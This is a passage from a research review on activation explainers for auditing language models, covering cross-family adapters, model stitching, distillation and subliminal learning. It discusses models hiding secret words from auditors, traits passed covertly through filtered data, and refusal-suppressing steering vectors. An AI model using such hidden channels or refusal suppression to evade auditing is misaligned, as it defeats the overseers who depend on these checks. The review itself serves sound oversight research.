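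The information may be present, but training may not reward the explainer for mentioning it. The explainer is rewarded for reconstruction, so it does best by describing whatever accounts for most of the activation's variation. Suppose ramen accounts for 0.2% of that variation. Naming it could raise the fraction of variance explained from 0.700 to 0.702 at most, and quoting a few words of the input might raise it more. One variant, which received activations from twelve consecutive positions, quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Scores on book periods rose early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving, as we would expect if the explainer had replaced the period with details that earned more reward.

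Finally, the explainer may not yet have learned to report the information. Scores for secret words, and for concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, kept rising through most of training, so more or better training might help.

Whether an explainer finds the knowledge also depends on which layer the activations come from. For six Taboo models, the explainer found the secret word more reliably in activations from early layers than in those from layer 24, even though it had trained only on layer 24. A researcher who looked only at layer 24 could have wrongly concluded that the word was missing from the models' activations. An explainer that received activations from 28 layers at once did better on these models.

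### Predicting what a model would have done

Bazzani and Mossing cite *Would this change your answer?* as evidence that some information is absent. That paper also tested whether reading activations helps predict the effect of changing a prompt. An AI agent searched for odd behavior in models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

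A second agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behavior. In some runs, it could also make up to five queries to a tool that read Gemma's activations. The table shows the AUC for three models as the second agent, on 1,294 edits.

| Predicting model | Conversation only | With Activation Oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
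|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini perform considerably worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed the behavior. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behavior and 30% of those that didn't, but adding them to the prediction based on the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001.

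The tools sometimes changed the agent's mind for good reasons. Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text. No description of Gemma's activations mentioned this limitation, so the agent correctly inferred that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would not help. But in another case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, which misled the agent into predicting that changing the default would make no difference.

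Activations might plausibly lack this information. When Gemma reads a function with parameters called "max" and "min", its activations reflect how it processes those names. What it would do with "a" and "b" depends on its weights and on a computation it has not run. The missing information is therefore like a stored fact that the model has not needed to recall for the text. *Would this change your answer?* leaves open whether predicting such effects requires access to the weights or whether the information is in the activations and current tools fail to detect it.

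Other results suggest that the information is sometimes present. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors detected very accurately from a model's internal state whether a hint had changed its answer, although they were built on the model itself and may have computed the answer without the hint. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues used activations to predict how uncertain a model was about how to continue its reasoning. That is probably easier than predicting the effect of an edited prompt, because all the possible continuations follow from text the model has already read.

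### Mathematics without written working

In mathematics, it can be hard to tell information in the activations from an explainer's guess. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer 4,913 competition problems without writing any working. A judge then checked whether the explainer's description of the last activation before each answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. The score rose early in training and later fell, as it did for book periods. The early rise suggests that the activations contained something about the method. But the judge checked only that the method was plausible, so an explainer that recognized the type of problem could have guessed it.

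It is also unclear whether larger models work out their answers or remember them. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each solved 45 of 123 relatively easy competition problems without writing out their working. Before correct answers, 76% of the descriptions of Gemma's activations and 60% of those for Llama at least hinted at relevant reasoning, but only 16% for each model resembled a series of steps. Before wrong answers, the hints appeared in 14% of descriptions for Gemma and 21% for Llama. When Gemma correctly answered how many diagonals an octagon has, the description included both the formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer, 20. Gemma may have used the formula, or it may have remembered the answer and recalled the formula alongside it.

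An explainer could produce such hints by recognizing the problem and guessing a likely route to the answer. Accurate reconstruction does not rule this out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten let the second model rebuild the activation as accurately as a real description did.

The released explainers also reconstruct small differences between activations poorly. One test used a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar can buy and varied only the price of a can. For Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, the average activation across all versions was closer to each version's true activation than the reconstruction was, so the reconstruction error was larger than the effect of changing the price. Gemma's reconstructions still reflected some of the difference between versions, but Qwen's reflected almost none of it.

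## Whether activations can be carried between unlike models

A fact can be present in the target's activation without being usable by the explainer. Models from different families have activations of different sizes, represent the same distinction in different directions, and carry out the same stage of processing at different depths. An adapter has to correct for these differences before the explainer can describe the target's activations.

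If adapters worked well, an auditor could use one trusted explainer on many models, including models too large to be practical as their own explainers. In Anthropic's audits, the explainer started as a copy of the target, so it could have inherited the target's secrets. An explainer from another model family would avoid that complication.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching is a way to find out whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers take the early layers of a network A and the late layers of a network B, leave both unchanged, and train a small map between them. If A₁ stands for A's early layers, B₂ for B's late layers and T for the map, the stitched network turns an input x into

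h(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

A is the sender and B is the receiver. The usual measure is the accuracy lost by comparison with the whole receiver:

drop = accuracy of B − accuracy of h

If B classifies 92% of images correctly and the stitched network classifies 90% correctly, A's early layers provide nearly all the information B's late layers need. Researchers keep T simple, and often linear, because a powerful map could do the classification by itself.

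*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts two ways of training the map T. In task loss matching, T learns whatever makes the stitched network give the right answers. In direct matching, T learns to turn A's activation for an input into the activation B computes for the same input.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching for image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, and trained the map between networks on the classification task. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed stitching into a general tool for comparing networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They argued that two networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch even if their architectures were identical. On that view, a small drop in accuracy after stitching is evidence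 that the networks have learned similar things.

An explainer that reads activations from another model family is also part of a stitched network. The target supplies the early layers, the adapter maps their activations into the explainer, and the explainer supplies the remaining layers. If stitching can succeed for the wrong reasons, the explainer can also succeed for the wrong reasons.

### Successful joins between unrelated networks

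Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks can be stitched together successfully even when they represent very different information. One of their receivers had learned to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale images. The sender had learned to classify plain patches of colour and had never processed a digit. They trained the map between them on colour patches alone, with each of ten colours standing for one digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, while the receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits.

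They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to produce thousands of examples of each. A map from these vectors into a digit classifier also worked. When the receiver was a classifier of ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on the noise was below 5% if the noise entered before the first or second block of layers, 97% if it entered before the third, and 100% if it entered later. The receiver's accuracy on real photographs was 76%.

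Smith and colleagues think these joins work mainly because the sender's vectors form well-separated clusters. The map only has to move each cluster to a region that the receiver already associates with some answer, whatever the cluster originally represented. In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself but trained the map on shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers, so the researchers could choose which answer each cluster was matched to.

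The most striking of these results come from maps trained on a different task from the receiver's own, and Bansal and colleagues did not use stitching that way. The results also concern classifiers with a fixed set of answers. An explainer that writes sentences has far more possible outputs, and random noise is very unlikely to produce a good description of a text the map was never trained on. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the objection and attributes the problem to invariances, which are changes to an input that leave a network's representation the same. For instance, a network that recognises shapes may ignore colour, and ordinary stitching does not check for this. Smith and colleagues point out that a failed join is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a good map.

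For explainers, the main risk is an adapter trained on the answers that will appear in the test. If an auditor trains one on activations for a hundred invented people, paired with their favourite dishes, the adapter could learn to map Maria's vector to the explainer's region for ramen, much as the other map sent a colour to a digit. It could do this even if the target had learned only to tell Maria's name from the others. In the terms of the random-fact test, the adapter's weights would depend on K, so a correct answer would not show that the fact came from the target's activations.

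Direct matching has the opposite fault, because it trains the map to produce the activation that the explainer would have computed itself. The explainer lacks the information that Maria likes ramen, so a map trained this way on texts about Maria would learn to remove that fact. The safest course is to train the map on ordinary text before planting the facts, and keep it fixed afterward.

### Maps between language models

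Such a map could still carry a fact about Maria. Suppose it is affine, meaning a linear map plus a fixed offset, so that T(h) = hP + b. Suppose also that the target's activation for Maria is the sum of a part n for her name and a part r for ramen. Then

T(n + r) = nP + b + rP

The last term, r, is the same whoever likes ramen. If the map has learned from ordinary text to send r to the explainer's direction for ramen, it will do the same when r appears next to Maria's name. This requires the target to represent a recalled favourite dish in roughly the way it represents a dish mentioned in a text, which may not be true. If it is true, the adapter can transmit a fact without having learned it.

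Simple maps can transfer a good deal of the information in activations between related language models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) mapped activations between small and large models from the same family. (This is not the Chen group that wrote *SelfIE*.) They trained two affine maps together, one in each direction, to match the other model's activations directly, and added a penalty if a round trip failed to return the original activation. The table shows next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

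| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small into large and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

For GPT-2, the small model's early layers followed by the medium model's late layers predicted text about as well as the small model alone. Stitching worked much worse for Gemma. The loss rose from 2.36 for the large model to 3.28 for the stitched one, so the typical probability given to the right token fell by about 60%.

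The last column shows that little of this was due to lost information. When the researchers mapped the small Gemma model's activations into the large model's space and back, the small model worked almost as well as before. A map into a larger space can easily preserve everything, so this is an easy test to pass. But it shows that an adapter can deliver information that the receiver cannot fully use.

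Chen and colleagues also transferred probes and steering vectors between models. They trained a probe on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, then applied it to the larger model's activations after mapping them into the smaller model's activation space. The probe was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior, transferred less consistently. Vectors meant to make Gemma reply in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

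*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) shows that translated activations can closely match a model's own without being useful to it. A linear map translated the activations of a 160-million-parameter model for a 410-million-parameter model, which then answered multi-step questions. The translated activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the real ones, and the map explained about 88% of the variance in the real ones. Inserting them did not improve the answers over inserting nothing or passing a message in words. The test covered only one pair of small models and one insertion layer, and the smaller model may have had little to contribute. Unlike most explainers, the larger model also had no training in using the activations it received.

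These match scores are averages, and a planted fact may make up a very small part of an activation. If the ramen fact accounts for 0.2% of the variation, as in the earlier example, a map could lose it completely and still score 88%, because the 12% left unexplained is sixty times the fact's share.

All of the models in these two studies had a relative on the other side of the join. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, mapped between every ordered pair of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to eight billion parameters. Most earlier methods choose one sender layer for each receiver layer, usually the one at the same relative depth, so that layer 8 of 16 goes with layer 16 of 32. Theirs learns a mixture:

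x̂ₗ = f(αₗ₁x₁ + αₗ₂x₂ + … )

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the sender's activations at its successive layers, and x̂ₗ is the estimate of the receiver's activation at layer l. The weights αₗ₁, αₗ₂ and so on add up to 1 and depend on the text. The function f, which is the same for every layer, converts the weighted mixture into the receiver's format. For example, the mixture for the receiver's layer 10 might be 20% from the sender's layer 11, 50% from layer 12 and 30% from layer 13.

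The learned weights mostly followed relative depth but spread over a band of neighbouring layers, and restricting each mixture to a single layer made the results worse. The table compares the method with relative-depth pairing. "Right match" is how often the true activation for the same prompt was the closest to the estimate. The AUC columns show how well a probe built for the receiver detected wrong answers to trivia questions when applied to translated activations.

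| Sender and receiver | Right match, relative depth | Right match, learned mixture | AUC, relative depth | AUC, learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Smaller to larger | 0.686 | 0.808 | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The mixture helped most when the two models came from different families, though pairs that included Gemma did worse than the rest. It was also better than the alternatives at transferring steering vectors that suppress refusals. Training used only about a thousand conversations, so some of the remaining error may come from a lack of data.

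Sudakov and colleagues' trivia test is interesting because the question's text does not state whether a model will answer wrongly. The AUC of 0.66 to 0.69 is well above chance, but Ashuach and colleagues found that models mostly succeed and fail on the same factual questions. A translated activation would therefore help the probe even if it conveyed only that the question is obscure, and nothing specific to one model's knowledge.

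### Captions from a model that has never seen a picture

The senders in these experiments were all language models, trained on text similar to the receivers'. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected models that differed much more: image encoders, which turn a picture into vectors, and GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They froze the encoders and GPT-J, and trained a single linear map on captioned pictures. The map converted the encoder's output for each picture into a series of vectors, which GPT-J received in place of words, followed by the phrase "A picture of".

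GPT-J has the concept of a squirrel and can write about one, but it can access the picture only through the map. This resembles an explainer that lacks a fact but has every concept needed to state it. The table compares four encoders. The caption score rewards informative words that also appear in human-written captions.

| Encoder's training | Caption score | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|
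| None (random weights) | 5.0 | 0.4% |
| Images only (BEIT) | 18.9 | 13% |
| Images with category labels (NF-ResNet50) | 28.5 | 43% |
| Images with written captions (CLIP) | 43.9 | 59% |

With CLIP, the linear map did better than a comparison system that scored 38.7, even though the researchers had also trained that system's image encoder and added trained layers to GPT-J. So a frozen language model can report something it did not know when a simple map carries that information over from a very different network.

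How specific the captions were depended on which image model supplied the activations. BEIT was trained on pictures without any words, and captions based on its activations rarely named the right animal. But the wrong animals were similar to the right ones. On average, the animal in the picture shared 62% of its listed properties, such as having claws or living in the jungle, with the animal it was most often mistaken for. The figure for CLIP was 59%. BEIT's activations apparently conveyed, for example, that an animal was small, furry and lived in woods, and GPT-J produced a likely name for it.

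Merullo and colleagues trained probes on the encoders to check whether the map was at fault. The probes showed that BEIT usually represented fine categories less well than the other encoders did. When they used a version of BEIT further trained to classify images, the caption score rose from 18.9 to 45.3. The original version's training images included plenty of squirrels, but its training didn't require it to separate them from rabbits the way the words do.

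GPT-J's learned associations also affected the captions. If it recognised a beach, it might mention someone building a sandcastle, whether or not the picture showed one. The researchers call this "runoff" and think its effect on their results is small. Question answering shows more clearly how little detail BEIT's vectors carried. After four worked examples, GPT-J answered 32% of questions about the pictures correctly with BEIT's vectors and 37% with no picture.

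The map in this experiment learned from about three million captioned pictures, so it had many chances to match vectors with common words. For an auditor, the equivalent would be an adapter trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The captions also describe information in the input, which anyone who looked at the pictures could have written down. The experiment shows that a text model can describe what another network has processed, but it doesn't test whether it can describe a fact stored in that network's weights.

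### Explainers for other families

An early design in *Meta-Models* (2024) used phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to answer yes-or-no questions about Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave Llama a prompt with examples of some behavior, such as writing negative replies, and inserted Llama's activations into phi-2's prompt. The behavior came from Llama's prompt, since they did not fine-tune the model.

Li and colleagues tried using Ministral to read Llama's activations, on the same questions about currencies, athletes and products as in their other tests, and mostly failed. With LatentQA training, the Llama explainer averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of question and the Ministral explainer averaged 0.08. On currencies, the score fell from 0.79 to zero. With Patchscopes and an affine map, Ministral averaged 0.08, but Llama itself scored only 0.12 in that setting, so the score had little room to fall.

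Li and colleagues used only one pair of layers, passing activations from Llama's layer 15 to Ministral's first layer. The LatentQA-trained explainer had no separate stage for learning to translate, so it had to learn Llama's format and how to answer questions about it at the same time, from a fairly small set of examples. They conclude only that more work is needed.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an explainer that adds this missing stage. Its adapter turns a single activation into a series of vectors that the explainer receives in place of words. The researchers first freeze the explainer and train the adapter on 469,000 examples so that the explainer can rebuild the target's input text. They then train the adapter together with a small add-on to the explainer, using about 950,000 questions and answers about such texts. The texts are at most 64 tokens long.

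For a Llama-3.1-8B target, this nearly eliminated the gap. The scores below measure how close each answer is in meaning to the reference answer.

| Explainer reading Llama-3.1-8B | All questions | Questions about facts in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same method | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.369 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-4B, add-on trained on another target | 0.346 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LatentQA-trained | 0.370 | 0.408 |
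| Llama-3.1-8B, Activation Oracle | 0.362 | 0.397 |

The Qwen explainer is half the size of Llama and from a different family, yet it roughly matched two established kinds of explainer built from Llama. It also worked on other targets, scoring 0.354 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.377 on Yi-1.5-34B. Models usually still explained themselves slightly better, which fits the advantage Li, Guo and colleagues found, but most of that advantage disappeared once the adapter had enough training.

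In the third row, the add-on had learned to answer questions using Qwen's own activations, and the researchers trained only a new adapter for Llama. The score fell only slightly, so the skill of answering questions carries over from one target to another. Each target and each layer still needs its own adapter, which has about 240 million parameters in the standard design.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The base explainer did poorly without activations, especially on factual questions, and adding an untrained adapter did not help. With the trained add-on but no activations, the explainer did much better on classification, where it could learn the likely answers, but still did far worse than the full system on facts and summaries. This is the control that Jakkli and colleagues asked for, and it shows that much of the explainer's success on facts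 came from the activations. Leaving out the first stage of training lowered every score.

Larger explainers generally interpret Llama's activations better. Qwen models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.323, 0.369, 0.368 and 0.388. The 8B model scored about the same as the 4B model on this measure but higher on measures of shared wording. An explainer does not need to be as large as its target, though.

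Training an explainer on some kinds of question did not automatically make it good at others. It scored 0.143 on factual questions after training only on classification and summaries, and 0.361 after joint training on all three. Questions about things the target knows that are not in the text are even further from the training data than new kinds of question about the text.

AVPO, the method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that answers questions from a rebuilt text, uses the same kind of adapter. The table compares two explainers, a copy of the target and Qwen3-4B. A text counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

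| Target and stage of training | Score, copy of target | Repetitive, copy of target | Score, Qwen3-4B | Repetitive, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before preference training | 0.458 | 1% | 0.389 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one round | 0.511 | 16% | 0.472 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best round | 0.608 | 28% | 0.624 | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, before preference training | 0.473 | 0% | 0.411 | 1% |
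| Mistral-Small-24B, one round | 0.523 | 30% | 0.503 | 2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, best round | 0.587 | 56% | 0.638 | 30% |

In the last row, a 4-billion-parameter explainer beat a 24-billion-parameter copy of the target at reading the target's activations. This is the strongest result so far for an explainer from another model family. Even a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.520 on Mistral, about the same as the 0.516 scored by a LatentQA-trained copy of Mistral.

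Qwen's lead is less secure than it looks from the final scores. For both targets, the copy of the target was ahead before preference training and after one round of it. For Mistral, the copy also started repeating itself much sooner, so it may have lost because its training went badly rather than because Qwen had better access to the information. Even the best rounds produce poor prose. The answering model can extract a fact from a text that states it five times, but a person may find such a text much less useful.

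### Reading the text and reading the model

These explainers show that differences in format do not prevent a model from one family from reading another family's activations. They provide more limited evidence about whether an explainer can describe knowledge that only the target has, because the questions are about the target's input. The target reads a short passage, and the explainer has to say what the passage was about or recover a detail from it, which someone with the passage could do without either model.

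The training favours information that is in the input. Suppose the target reads "My name is Maria", its activation also encodes ramen, and the AVPO explainer writes "My name is Maria and I love ramen". The reward compares this with the original sentence, which doesn't mention food, so the addition doesn't raise the reward and may lower it. The first stage of the Universal Activation Verbalizer has the same bias. An explainer trained this way could learn to ignore the part of the activation that an auditor wants, even if the adapter delivers it intact.

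The table sorts the best evidence by whether the two models belong to the same family and by what the explainer had to report.

| | Input information | Target-only knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | Yes. A Llama explainer reading Llama scored 0.608 with AVPO. | Yes, but limited. Karvonen and colleagues' explainers gave about 14% of planted facts, against 5% without training. Explainers for concealed words named a copy's own word far more often than another copy's. |
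| Different family | Yes. Qwen3-4B scored 0.638 on Mistral-Small-24B, against 0.587 for a copy of Mistral. | Not tested by any of the explainers above. The nearest evidence is Sudakov and colleagues' transfer of probes that detect wrong answers. |

The fourth cell matters most to an auditor who has no close relative of the target to build on, but no candidate study fully fits it. *Meta-Models* paired models from different families, but the behavior to be detected was in the prompt. Li and colleagues planted facts, but used explainers from the target's family in those experiments, and their trial across families used the ordinary questions. Sudakov and colleagues' probes predict what a model will get wrong, which is not in the text, but they give a single score instead of naming a fact, and much of that score could reflect difficulty shared across models.

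A direct test would require few new methods. Researchers could train a Qwen explainer and its adapter on the original Llama, using ordinary text. They could then fine-tune a copy of Llama on biographies with randomly assigned tastes, give it the prompt "My name is Maria", and pass the resulting activation through the unchanged adapter. This would meet the conditions of the random-fact test, so a score reliably above chance would show that a fact had been transferred from one model family to the other. Researchers should also run the same explainer on activations from the original Llama to measure how often it names the right dish by chance.

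The experiment could also be run without planting facts. Yi-1.5-34B can presumably answer many obscure factual questions that Qwen3-4B cannot. Researchers could collect such questions, give Yi a text that names the subject but omits the answer, and test whether Qwen does better with Yi's activation than with the text alone. This would be closer to an auditor's situation, but it is harder to be sure that Qwen never learned a real fact than that it never learned about an invented person.

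The result of either test is hard to predict from the other three cells, because an adapter may lose more of some kinds of information than others. If it lost the same small share of everything, the score on planted facts would fall only slightly below the 14% that Karvonen and colleagues found within a family. But adapters learn to preserve what their training rewards, which so far has been the content of the text. A recalled fact is probably much fainter in the activation than the words the target has just read. An explainer's output already follows its own priors unless the evidence against them is strong, so a faint signal could be lost entirely. An adapter trained partly on other planted facts, about people who do not appear in the test, might preserve more of it.

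## What other transfers of knowledge between models show

Knowledge can also move between models without an adapter. A model can train on another model's outputs, which changes its own weights, or it can keep its weights fixed and receive the other model's internal states as it runs. Both methods have given models knowledge they lacked, but only the first stores that knowledge in the receiving model's weights. This difference matters because an explainer is supposed to report the target's knowledge without storing it.

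### A digit the student never saw

Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) showed how much those outputs can convey in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. For each image, a classifier of handwritten digits assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. It might give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and swap those probabilities for another 2. A student that matches these probabilities learns which 2s look like 3s.

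Probabilities this small have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues softened them. If zᵢ is the network's score for digit i, the softened probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … )

where T is called the temperature. At T = 1, the odds of 2 over 3 in the example are a million to one. At T = 20, which they used for their main comparison, the odds are about two to one.

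The teacher network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's softened outputs.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about threes only from how strongly the teacher rated other digits as resembling them. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors arose because its baseline score for "3" was too low. When the researchers raised that score by the amount that worked best on the test set, the student got 98.6% of the threes right.

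The student did need an output for "3", which it had from the start as one of its ten outputs. An explainer that has the word "ramen" but not the fact about Maria is in a similar position. But after training, the student could recognise threes without the teacher, so its answer for a new image would not show how the teacher classified that image.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

The teacher's outputs in the digit experiment concerned digits, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, and the copy came to prefer owls too.

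According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), subliminal learning appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. It did not appear when the model being trained and the model that generated its data had different origins, for instance when a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize it, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights and certain conditions hold. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on some input then change by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. One small training step towards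 those outputs, using squared error, changes the student's weights by

s = ε JᵀJΔ

where ε is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · s = ε |JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers.

In an invented example, raising one weight makes a model slightly more likely to write 742 and slightly more likely to favour owls. If fine-tuning raised that weight in the teacher, a student with the same starting weights can learn to write 742 as often as the teacher does by raising the same weight, which also makes it more likely to favour owls. In a model with different starting weights, the change that makes 742 more likely might have no effect on its preference for owls.

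The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it does not cover models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues studied this with small Pythia models, whose starting weights and order of training data they could vary separately. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal was stronger than that of every control student, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

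| Relation between teacher and student | Beat every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is significantly above chance, so the effect does not require shared starting weights, although they made it much stronger in Pythia. Among OLMo models, the same-model advantage was smaller, and sharing only the starting weights helped no more than sharing only the training data.

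Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

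### Why another model may miss the signal

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the activations. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations by a roughly constant vector, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along this direction removed more than half of the trait.

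Adding such a vector has some effects that would make sense in any model, such as more talk of cats, and others specific to one model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. The filtered data contain only the model-specific effects. A student built from the same model can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it the love of cats. In another model, adding the vector for cats may produce a preference for different numbers. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

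An activation could contain similarly model-specific traces of what the target has learned. An explainer built from a closely related model might interpret these traces correctly, but one from another family would need an adapter that had learned to interpret them.

A transfer can also fail because of the receiving model. Tang and colleagues used snapshots of Pythia models from different points in their original training as teachers and students. In one set of experiments, where the student was trained to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a very early snapshot could pass a preference to later ones, but it acquired almost nothing from later ones, even though their preference was stronger. Likewise, when an explainer fails to describe a model's knowledge, the cause could lie in either the explainer or the model.

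Subliminal learning can transfer more than preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill no model could have learned from ordinary text. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and replies to everyday instructions, with all digits and task-related words removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. Before this training, the student almost never answered in the right format.

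The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but explained none of the variation.

Even when the prompt described the network's exact architecture or included 128 worked examples, the original model did worse than if it had always given the average answer. An explainer could therefore describe a skill like this accurately and still leave its reader unable to perform it.

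Dubiński and colleagues improved a student model's existing skill at counting letters by training it on unrelated replies from a teacher that was good at the task. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Nemotron, a student from another model family, scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's replies, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill but did not learn it from the teacher's text.

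### Passing internal states in place of text

Researchers who build teams of models look for alternatives to text because writing a message takes time and discards much of what the sender has computed. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), one model pauses at a middle layer, combines its activation with another model's, and continues. On coordination games and reasoning tests, this improved results by up to 27.0% over communication in words and used less than a quarter of the computation.

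Most of the later methods pass a key-value cache. As a model processes text, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. Later positions use the key to compute how much attention to give that token, and the value is the information they take from it. A receiver with access to another model's cache can attend to text that the other model has processed.

The format matters here too. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) swapped caches between Qwen3 models of different sizes whose caches had the same shape. The 4-billion-parameter model still scored 83% on a science test when it used the 8-billion-parameter model's cache in place of its own. The larger model scored only 39% with the smaller model's cache, and the score for two smaller models was about 24%, close to chance on questions with four options. Blending the two caches worked much better than swapping them,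 and sometimes produced a higher score than either model got alone. Khare did not compare this with blending in a cache from an unrelated question, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the sender's knowledge.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a network called a fuser to convert the sender's cache and add it to the receiver's. Both models read the same question, and neither model's weights changed. Across three senders, the receiver's accuracy rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on average, 3 to 5 points more than when the sender communicated by text. Text was at a disadvantage, however, because the sender could write only one sentence of background knowledge and was instructed not to give the answer.

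The receiver correctly answered questions it had got wrong alone. With a more complex fuser and a much stronger sender, it got 72% of the questions the sender could answer right, even though its accuracy without help was only 36%. But the fuser had trained on similar questions, so it could have made the receiver better at them regardless of what the sender knew.

One of Fu and colleagues' controls suggests that this happened. When they used a second copy of the receiver as the sender, the system kept 85 to 90% of its gain on the four tests. They attribute the rest of the gain to the original sender's different understanding of the questions.

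### Swapping the message

A more direct check is to give the receiver a message the sender produced for a different question. If the score stays the same, the receiver was not using what the sender had worked out about the current question. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, ran this test on Cache-to-Cache and on their own method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first three rows use a general knowledge test called MMLU-Redux. In the last row, each model has half of the evidence needed to answer.

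| Method, sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Another question's message | Right message | Sender alone | Sender's draft as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
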